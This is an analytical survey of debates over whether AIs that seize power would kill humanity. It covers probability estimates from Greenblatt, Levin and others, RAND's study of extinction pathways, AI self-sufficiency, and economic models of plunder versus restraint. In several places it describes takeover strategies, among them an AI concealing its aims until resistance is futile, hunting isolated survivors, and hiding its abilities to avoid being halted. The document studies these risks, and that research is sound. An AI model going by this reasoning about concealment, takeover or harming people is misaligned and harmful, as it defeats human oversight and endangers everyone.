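A critic of Greenblatt's notes replied that it is a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a slight share of its resources on them. If AIs can reach a billion galaxies and preserving the Earth means giving up one, the loss is only a billionth of the total, but it is also about a hundred billion stars, with which the AI could do a great deal. Similarly, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would not spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples, but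 would spend it all on peaches unless they got tired of them.

To put the disagreement in symbols, let *W* be everything that the AI will ever control and *c* the fraction that it loses by sparing people, so that it gives up *cW* if it spares them. An AI that devotes a fixed share *s* of what it controls to people will spare them whenever *s* is larger than *c*, however large *W* is. An AI that values their survival at a fixed amount *v* will spare them only if *v* is larger than *cW*, which becomes less likely as *W* grows.

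A reader's comment on Redwood Research's site, where Greenblatt also published the notes, describes an example of the second kind of AI. This AI loses one unit of value for each killing of a living person, and a star that it can use as it likes is worth 1,000 units. It would therefore give up as many as eight million stars to spare eight billion people. The reader concludes that it would slow its expansion to let people live, because eight million stars are worth far more to it than the solar system. But eight million stars are less than a ten-thousandth of a large galaxy, so if the AI had to give up a whole galaxy of that size to spare people, it would kill them all.

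Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares slightly, in his sense, would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning how enormous a billionth was. He distinguishes this from a slight preference, which he agrees could lose out to a better use of the resources. He thinks slight caring is fairly natural, because people have it. Even people with rather utilitarian views, he says, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers, and his critics think he has mistaken this weakness for a general feature of minds. One commenter argued that a mind with this weakness would also be worse at many other things.

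Neither side has any evidence about superintelligences. Humans do seem to behave as Greenblatt describes, at least judging by what they say about such cases, but they are a single example, and none of them has faced a choice with a galaxy at stake. Christiano thinks humans would collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, even though evolution was not aimed at producing such kindness. AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing, and people reward them for at least appearing kind. He therefore sees no good reason to be confident that they will end up a million times less kind than humans.

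Soares and Yudkowsky concede that an AI might care slightly about something related to people, but they doubt that this would help the people now alive very much. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the right kind of caring as "a narrow target". People who set out to preserve nature might one day alter it thoroughly, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI that was fond of something like humans might replace them with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing them. Christiano answers that anyone who wants to help creatures that can talk will ask them and learn that they do not want to be killed. His answer applies to an AI that cares about what people want, but not to one that merely likes having something human-shaped around.

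An AI might also spare humans without being fond of them. One commenter suggests that AIs might pick up from human culture a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would never bother to create humans, but it would leave alone the ones it found. However, if tiny motives can decide what happens to the Earth, tiny harmful ones can too. An AI might faintly want to make the planet more beautiful, or to maximise obedience to the law, in some way that leaves no room for the inhabitants. Greenblatt replies that it could do whatever it liked with the Earth and still keep the people somewhere else using few of its resources.

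### Greenblatt's estimate

Although Christiano thinks sparing people would take very few resources, he puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%. He considers three causes more likely than simple indifference. AIs at war with one another might grab resources or build as fast as possible, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them wins, even if it wouldn't matter to AIs as a whole. Weak AIs might have to kill many people, or threaten to, in order to take over. Or AIs might want something besides more resources. They might be impatient, want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or not like humans very much.

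In his notes, Greenblatt uses similar considerations to estimate a set of probabilities, all conditional on a takeover by misaligned AIs. By takeover he means that the AIs seize effectively all power, and not through deals with humans that they mostly honour. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them when they would object even after thinking about it, or rewires them into very different people without their informed consent. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human, in this sense, within 300 years.

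His largest category is industrial growth, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive at perhaps 85%. But he gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are locked in an industrial race in which any AI that spares people falls far behind, or never get round to acting on it. Large organisations are rather bad at looking after very small priorities, even ones that take little effort. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore roughly 70% (85% × 80%).

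He then adjusts for perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people, which would overcome most of these obstacles. He also allows that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is about a 25% chance that growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
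|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | About 25% chance that a large fraction die; 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or transform people | About 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth does not cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

He thinks it unlikely but possible that an AI would actively want to kill humans. Humans are prominent in everything that AIs learn from, so an AI could end up with peculiar desires about them. Somebody might also pay it to harm people as part of a threat. The takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, depending partly on how weak the AI is. Earlier failed attempts could also be deadly. But an AI that still needed human allies for a time might do better by killing few people.

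The three chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average death toll to roughly half of everyone alive. This average combines cases in which everyone dies with others in which most people live, so it is not a prediction that half the population will survive.

Christiano thinks perhaps 60% of the AIs' motive to spare people would come from trade with parties other than humans, and 40% from the AIs' own kindness. An AI might expect to meet aliens one day who would trade for living humans. It might also respond to parties it can never meet, if it has good enough reason to believe that they would reward kindness. In Christiano's example, people who kept control of their own AIs could simulate AIs that falsely believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave well.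 An AI that really had defeated humanity could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it might be kind in case it was.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the trade. In a later comment he put the chance that AIs would spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people, purely because they cared, at about 35%. Without the trade, and with his other assumptions unchanged, the chance that people survive industrial growth falls from roughly 70% to about 30%. The reader on Redwood's site, who doubts both the trade and the kindness, gives all the reasons for caring a combined chance of no more than 10–15%. Another critic notes that aliens could want many things, including frozen copies of humans for study. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death.

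He has also become less optimistic. In the same later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If he meant extinction from growth alone, his total would now be about a third. He described the original notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative. Other people's estimates are just as unstable. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about a third when somebody asked why it was so high, and later to 20%.

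### Levin's estimate

The researcher John Clark Levin disagreed with Greenblatt in 2026 about the likely death toll. He expects either relatively few people to die or nearly everyone. He estimates a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction survive, powerless, in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

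Levin gives several reasons for thinking that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People would resist if an AI began boiling the oceans, so they would either stop it early or force it to destroy them. Societies under attack also tend to hold out for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths from an epidemic low until they overflow, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody, and roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle are just violent enough to kill half the passengers.

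The comparison is less convincing for a deliberate attack than for a crash, because an attacker can choose when to stop. Greenblatt considers it an open question whether an AI would gain much by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. If it would not, a takeover could well kill billions of people and leave billions alive. The point about resistance is harder to dismiss, because the estimates of a billionth or less rest on the assumption that people can be moved into shelters without a fight. Sparing a population that fights back takes more resources, at least for an AI that has not already won completely.

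Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would weigh gains and losses so rationally. He says that when present AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona, so a future AI might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit this description very well, because they had a definite purpose. But an AI can make mistakes without being mad, and Greenblatt lists irrationality among the reasons why a small motive might fail.

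Levin's 29% can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25%, because Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened, while Levin's three percentages cover every outcome, including those in which people keep control. Given a takeover, Levin puts expected deaths at about 89% of humanity and Greenblatt puts them at 50%. One gets 89% by counting all of the 29% and the 8% as takeovers and none of the 63%, and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the 8%. If Levin reached 89% this way, he leaves practically no room for AIs that take over and let nearly everyone live, which Greenblatt thinks is quite possible. Christiano's 50% for billions of deaths also assumes a takeover. Each of these numbers is one person's judgement, and nobody has data on takeovers with which to check it.

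### Where Soares and his critics agree

Soares, who posts online as So8res, answered Greenblatt with two objections but gave no numerical estimate. He expects that any weak preference about humans would become distorted, and that the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. He also doubts that AIs are likely to copy people and sell the copies to aliens, and he thinks most versions of that plan include a step that ordinary people would call death. The two therefore disagree partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would accept it on reflection. Soares thinks it is misleading to tell people they will survive if their bodies burn and something wakes up in an alien zoo a billion years later.

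Both of them think that a takeover would cost humanity its future even if nobody died. Soares says that people would at best end up as something like zoo animals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a milder version as a likely outcome. If AIs have at least slight goodwill towards people, everyone might live very well, but on a tiny allowance of resources that would never grow. Greenblatt doubts that anyone's plans should depend much on whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people. One of Soares's critics objects that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, so warnings should be accurate about whether people would be killed.

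The period before an AI is fully in control is probably the most dangerous for humans, because an AI that could still lose may gain a lot by killing them. Once it has won completely, it can spare everyone using very little of its resources. Humans also have the most influence before then, because they can still affect what AIs care about and what deals AIs are offered. Greenblatt notes that measures too weak to prevent a takeover in the long run could still save many people from the failed attempts that come before it.

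## Whether AIs could kill every human: the RAND study

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they all assume that it could. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested this assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy.

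The three RAND researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then looked for one that would refute it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. Failing to find such a scenario wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because there may be scenarios that the researchers didn't think of.

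The RAND researchers examined three technologies and reached a different conclusion about each. They found that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. For pathogens, they could neither show that extinction was likely nor rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would still have to reach them.

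Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, but far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team adds that it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

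They derived four conditions from these cases. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer expects an attempt to fail if any one of the four is missing, and he says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

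### From mass death to extinction

Extinction is much harder to bring about than mass death. If something killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, the number of survivors would be:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, puts the minimum needed at between 100 and 1,000. She notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She considers extinction fairly unlikely with 800,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe also destroyed much infrastructure and cooled the climate for a time. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

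Who survives also matters. The Franklin expedition, more than a hundred well-equipped explorers, slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could feed themselves without modern industry.

Rodriguez is optimistic largely because the survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez makes similar calculations and warns that they understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked.

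An AI that was still searching for people would threaten every group of survivors at once, whereas a drought affects only one region. The AI could also use what it learned from finding one group to find the next. If it could repeat an attack that killed 99.99% of people, the second attack would reduce 800,000 survivors to 80. Even if each attack killed only 90% of those left, ten attacks would kill practically everyone. These sums are too pessimistic in one respect, because survivors tend to be the hardest people to reach, so the same method would probably kill a smaller share of them next time. But the AI could change its methods, and it would not have to hurry.

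Vermeer and colleagues say that an AI would have to follow up a pandemic by attacking isolated communities, and that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single method would need to be almost perfect. They add that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The 800,000 survivors are therefore reassuring only if the AI can't attack again.

### Taking control before killing

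The Existential Risk Observatory replied to the study a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that a future AI need not limit itself to three technologies, and that researchers can't reliably predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are. It also thought Vermeer and colleagues had overlooked the usual way of taking power, which is to show enough strength that people stop resisting. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction by any means and at any pace.

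The example does show that conquest can require few deaths. But people usually surrender because they expect to live, and if they knew that an AI meant to kill them all, they would have little to lose by fighting on. So an AI that planned extermination would have to hide its aim until resistance no longer mattered. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 hides its aim for years.

A reader defended RAND's narrow scope, arguing that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools and that the critics should have described a strategy the study had missed. The Observatory answered that anyone who controls a population can kill it even with simple technology, as many genocides have shown. This is a good answer, but it assumes an AI that already rules, while Vermeer and colleagues mostly consider one that must act in secret while humans still run the world. They can be right that such an AI would face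 great difficulties even if the Observatory is right that a ruling AI would not.

The study is also based on technology close to today's. Its conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on existing constraints and the current number of warheads. An AI civilisation with its own industry could build whatever it lacked. The conclusion is still useful for judging what an AI could do in the next few years, but it becomes less relevant as AIs gain factories.

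The condition that the attacker must intend extinction has a similar weakness. The team reasoned that nobody could heat the planet enough by accident, because doing so would take a long effort hidden from human observers. That is convincing as long as humans could stop the work once they noticed it. After a takeover, AIs could ruin the climate without hiding it, as a by-product of the industrial growth that worries Christiano and Greenblatt.

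Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also doubt that a catastrophe requires intent, but they support RAND on another point. Evidence that AI could do terrible damage is not evidence that it could kill everyone, because people would also have to fail to stop the damage, fail to adapt to it and fail to preserve a surviving population. Each of these failures needs its own explanation. Most of them may share one explanation, but only if an AI civilisation already controls the world, since nobody could then intervene and survivors would have no refuge that the AIs could not reach.

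### Operating without human labour

Vermeer and colleagues expect that a deadly enough pandemic would also shut down "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on". An AI that attacked too early would therefore probably destroy itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a comparison of opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic who expects AIs to become superintelligent before they can sustain themselves, so that if civilisation collapsed, the AIs would die out and some humans would survive. This is a strong argument against an early attack by an AI that aims to survive, but it also gives such an AI a reason to wait until it can sustain itself.

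In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra tries to define when the wait would end. It would end once a population of AIs, with the chips, power stations, mines and robots that support them, could go on making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. There would probably be a period in which robots did most of the work and nobody was sure whether they could replace the few remaining human workers.

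The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He gives less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it will never happen, and his median estimate is 50 years. Robots can dance, but they are much worse than people at handling objects delicately, and a robot that breaks down every week is of little use in a distant mine. Once someone has built a robot that can do what a human body can, he expects producing hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones to take another 10 to 20 years.

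Lee also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the workers' knowledge was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. If she is right, progress in AI could suddenly make existing robots much more capable. In another paper, RAND similarly warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

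The danger to humans may depend more on how many human workers AIs still need than on when they stop needing any. Cotra and Lee both think that AIs now need tens of millions. Lee imagines people with cameras and earpieces carrying out an AI's instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra fears that once AIs need only a few thousand workers, they could find enough people to coerce or recruit. An AI in that position could exterminate almost everyone else but keep the workers alive, so humans would not go extinct, at least until it had built enough robots to replace the workers.

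An AI's need for human maintainers does not protect people in every scenario. The team's conditions for extinction by geoengineering include industrial capacity, concealment and the aim of extinction, but not the ability to survive without humans. This is probably because the greenhouse gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. An AI that did not care about its own survival could therefore start the process even if it would fail without its maintainers.

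### Which power could meet the conditions

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about humans using powerful AI as a weapon and about humans losing control of it. The first danger corresponds to obedient AIs and the second to AIs with their own aims, while transhumans fit neither. Vermeer and colleagues applied their conditions only to AI, so extending them to the other two powers is a matter of judgement.

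| RAND's condition | AIs with their own aims | Transhumans | Humans commanding obedient AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of extinction | Probably rare, and perhaps unnecessary after a takeover | Possible, but most would want their own kind to live | Possible, but most would want themselves and their allies to live |
| Control of physical systems | They must seize it or persuade people to grant it | Much the same, though they may start with wealth or office | They may already own the systems |
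| Deception | Needed until people can no longer resist | Needed until people can no longer resist | Needed less, because the AIs do not have to be deceived |
| Operating without other humans | Possible once robots can do all the work | Possible with enough robots | Possible once the AIs can do all the work |

AIs with their own aims could most easily do without any living humans, because they do not eat or breathe and could survive on a planet that no longer supported people. But they are less likely to want extinction for its own sake, and Greenblatt gives that motive little weight. An AI that killed people to stop them building a rival would have little reason to hunt down the last isolated fishing village, which could not build one.

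Transhumans could have the hatred or fear that indifferent AIs lack. But those with living bodies need air, food and a bearable climate, so they could not use some of the most thorough methods without endangering themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki count humans as extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so enhanced people who still belonged to the species could kill everyone else without causing extinction. Uploads could cause human extinction and survive it, even if they thought of themselves as human.

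People who command obedient AIs would usually want themselves and some allies to survive, so they are more likely to exterminate their enemies than the whole species. A commander who wanted everyone dead, himself included, would be an exception. His AIs could carry out the order after he died, without needing any aims of their own. If he had sole control, nobody else would have to agree. A committee like the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would offer some protection against a single member who wanted this.

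Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, along with research on AI safety. The first three would make an attack harder whoever planned it. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The Observatory considers his wait-and-see approach irresponsible. His measures would be much less effective against an attacker with its own mines and factories, because it could ignore government inspectors and build weapons to replace the ones governments had given up.

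## Several rival superintelligences: an economic model of plunder and restraint

An AI that could survive without humans might still keep them alive if it wanted what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when greed alone would restrain such an AI. He assumes a superintelligence that wants more resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his running example, it needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

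Economists have long asked why rulers and bandits often don't take everything they could. Thompson applies their answers to AI in four situations, removing one human defence after another.

### From punishment to a single chance

At first, humans can still punish the AI. It moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can let the theft go, or they can take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, gains less from trade, and loses if punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if punishing it harms humans less than the theft does. Otherwise it steals and humans put up with it, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

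Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong neighbours. The game now repeats forever, and in each period the local AI can trade, plunder everything, or take only part, which Thompson calls skimming. Humans can stay, attempt a useless punishment, or move some of their zinc production to a rival AI's territory. Thompson supposes that a single act of plunder would make humans leave for good. The AI never trades, because it gains more by skimming. If it is patient enough to care about the production it would lose, it skims and people stay; otherwise, it plunders them once and they leave.

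The threat to leave works only if the rival takes less than the local AI would by plundering, because refugees who would be treated the same everywhere have no reason to move. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but nothing in the model makes either happen.

If people can't move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is far stronger than the rest, humans face a single ruler and have no choices that matter. The ruler can trade with people, plunder them, or tax them, which means taking little enough that they still have a reason to produce. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest", which holds that a ruler who expects to collect from the same people for years loses income by ruining them. An AI therefore taxes people if it is patient and plunders them if it is not. A patient AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate to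 encourage people to invest. It might instead enslave them, though Thompson thinks it would then have similar reasons to keep its slaves productive.

Finally, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs may soon displace it. Humans move first and produce only enough to live on, because the AI would steal any surplus. The AI can then seize the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for goods they haven't made yet. Let *E* be what those goods are worth to it, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. It pays in advance if *βE* ≥ *I*. With *E* at 50 and *I* at 30, *β* must be at least 0.6. People then deliver the goods, because otherwise the AI would take what they have left. Thompson adapts this model from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

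Like the bandits, the AI in the model wants goods that people have yet to produce. But an AI might want things that already exist and that people can't withhold by refusing to work, such as the land they live on or, as Soares argued, the matter in their bodies.

### How patient the AI has to be

The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims and whether a sole ruler taxes. Let *S* be the AI's gain from taking everything once, *T* its gain per period from taking only a part, and *s* its gain per period after plunder, when people produce little or have moved away. Let *δ* be its discount factor, which is higher the more patient the AI is.

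Restraint is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Plunder is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δ*(*S* − *s*), so the condition is

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. By plundering, the AI gains an extra 60 at once and loses 30 in every later period. It will hold back if it cares enough about those later periods, which here means a discount factor of at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

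Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a mind that can keep backup copies of itself has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead. He also warns against a proposal from AI safety research to give AIs short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, its short-sightedness would make it more likely to plunder.

But a long life doesn't guarantee this kind of patience. An AI that can invest the resources it seizes has a reason to want them early, even if it cares equally about every period. If its industry grows by 50% per period, a unit of zinc today is worth 1.5 units next period, so a unit next period is worth 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a unit today. This is the threshold in the example, so if industry grew any faster, the AI would gain more from plunder than from restraint. The explosive growth that many people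 expect after an intelligence explosion could therefore make a very long-lived AI behave like an impatient one.

### Replacing people

Thompson concludes that full plunder occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion depends on human output remaining valuable to the AI. In the model, the AI gets only *s* per period forever after plundering, because it has nobody else to do the work.

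Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc and far better at designing spacecraft. It would then do best to spend its computing power on spacecraft and leave the mining to people.

But the AI could build machines to do the mining. The following extension is this reference's own. Suppose replacing people costs the AI 50 now, and it collects nothing from them while it builds the machines. From the next period on, the machines yield 60 per period, using the land and energy that people had used. Replacement is then worth −50 + 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

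| Discount factor | Plunder | Taxation | Replacement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 10 | Plunder |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 190 | Taxation |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 490 | Replacement |

Taxation is now an AI's best choice only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.82. With a lower discount factor, the AI is too impatient to preserve what people will produce later. With a higher one, it is patient enough to invest in something better, so great patience no longer protects humans.

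The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If replacement costs *K* and then yields *R* per period, it beats taxation when *δ* is greater than (*T* + *K*)/(*R* + *K*). That fraction is less than 1 whenever *R* is greater than *T*. So a sufficiently patient AI will replace the humans if machines yield more than taxed humans, however much the machines cost to build, but it will never do so if machines yield less.

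The extension also somewhat favours humans, because it makes the AI choose a single policy. An AI that plundered first and spent part of the proceeds on machines would get 100 − 50 + 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*). At a discount factor of 0.8 that is 290, compared with 200 from taxation. With these numbers, taxation would never be the best choice, whatever the discount factor.

An AI could replace people without exterminating them, but once it no longer profited from their work, it would spare them only out of kindness or for some outside reward. It can't replace people until machines can do their work, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that will happen. Until then, the incentive Thompson describes may give people some real protection.

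The same incentives apply to other rulers. Transhumans who lived off the work of ordinary people would have a reason to keep them productive until machines could do the work better. People who command obedient AIs could lose that reason even sooner, since their AIs are what would replace the workers. Unlike an AI, members of both groups might still have relatives or friends among the people they no longer needed.

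### Why comparative advantage does not settle the matter

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading, given the resources each already has. The stronger party might still gain more by taking the weaker party's resources and giving them to a better worker.

Horses are the usual example, and Soares used them too. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, 3.25 million horses were at work in Britain in 1901, and fewer than two million were left by 1924. Clark points out that all of them could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed. The horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but this did not keep them alive.

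Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a condition for mutually beneficial trade between people and an AI that doesn't care about them at all. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation, and let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can leave both sides better off only if 1 − *θ*, the fraction of output the AI would lose without human cooperation, is greater than *x*. If people need 8% of resources, there is room for a deal when the AI would lose 20% of its output without them, but not when it would lose only 5%, even though people still contribute something.

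This condition depends on whether the AI still needs people, not on how capable it is. An AI that becomes twice as productive gains twice as much from cooperation but also produces twice as much on its own. Better technology helps people in one respect, by letting them live as well as before on a smaller share. But Mohseni argues that they will always need some land, food and energy, and once *θ* reaches 1, an AI with no concern for them loses something by leaving them even that.

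People also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this damage relative to what the AI can produce, so a threat that would cripple a small AI economy might barely matter to a large one. In this model, people with neither kind of leverage stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them.

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that dependence declines as AI improves. New tasks for people might keep appearing, and trade could then continue to protect people. The benchmark is also demanding, since people who were worse off than before AI could still be alive and might not be badly off. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that trade will keep life good, but it doesn't show that the end of trade would kill everyone.

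### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference in nature

Kiel Brennan-Marquez reaches a more optimistic conclusion from evolutionary biology and game theory. He argues that powerful parties with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. For example, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. Biologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Divers generally swim away from jellyfish rather than exterminate them, and most people ignore plankton. Brennan-Marquez expects misaligned AIs to treat people similarly.

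He anticipates the objection that AIs will be far more capable than any animal. Greater capability would make it easier to exterminate people, but also to avoid them or find work for them, so he sees no reason to expect the proportions to change. This doesn't follow, because one option could become easier by much more than the others. The AIs' reasons for choosing can also change, as in the extension above, where better machines make people less useful.

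The count of peaceful relationships is also misleading. Humans get along with most species because they want nothing those species have. A better comparison is with species that live where people want to farm or build, and Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has been very bad for the plants and animals of the rainforest. An AI might well ignore people if it wanted only to play Go, but it could not if it wanted to use the whole surface of the Earth.

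Mohseni discusses what happens when a useful partner stops being useful. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, began as separate organisms and then came to live inside larger cells. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domesticated animals survive largely because people control their breeding. Brennan-Marquez thinks domestication by an AI need not be a catastrophe, since a pet cat doesn't have to search for food. That is a fair point about survival, but people in that position would have lost all influence over their future.

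### The case for a negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett works at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AIs, and he favours faster AI development. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he argues that AIs would probably compromise with humans instead of fighting them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. He thinks this depends little on whether the two sides share values. Economists routinely assume that people care about different things, and those people mostly trade with one another.

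Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century. Unlike Greenblatt's estimate, this one does not assume an AI takeover.

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. Each side would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won, and both know the AI would have a 99% chance of winning everything. The AI then expects 94 from a war and humans expect −4, so any settlement that gives humans between 0 and 6 is better for both. The argument is appealing because such a settlement exists. Its main weakness is that humans get at most 6, and even less if the AI bargains well or if its losses from war fall.

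One of Barnett's critics accepts that negotiation is likely but doubts that the result would be good for people, because an AI would never concede more resources than it would need to exterminate them. That might be far less than eight billion people need to live on. Even if Barnett is right about war, a negotiated deal could still lead to mass death, perhaps with only a small part of humanity surviving.

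The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If humans in the example believe they have a 50% chance of winning, they expect 45 from a war and will refuse the 6 the AI is willing to give. In an exchange about such mistakes, Barnett accepted that they could plausibly cause a war, but did not think war was the default outcome.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests that such mistakes are especially likely between humans and AIs with roughly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand its internal workings, and the two sides analyse information differently. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or reveal its plans. Mohseni adds that people could make the problem worse by threatening to halt any AI that proved too capable. Even an AI that cared about people might then hide its abilities,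 if it wanted to continue its work and was unlikely to be caught.

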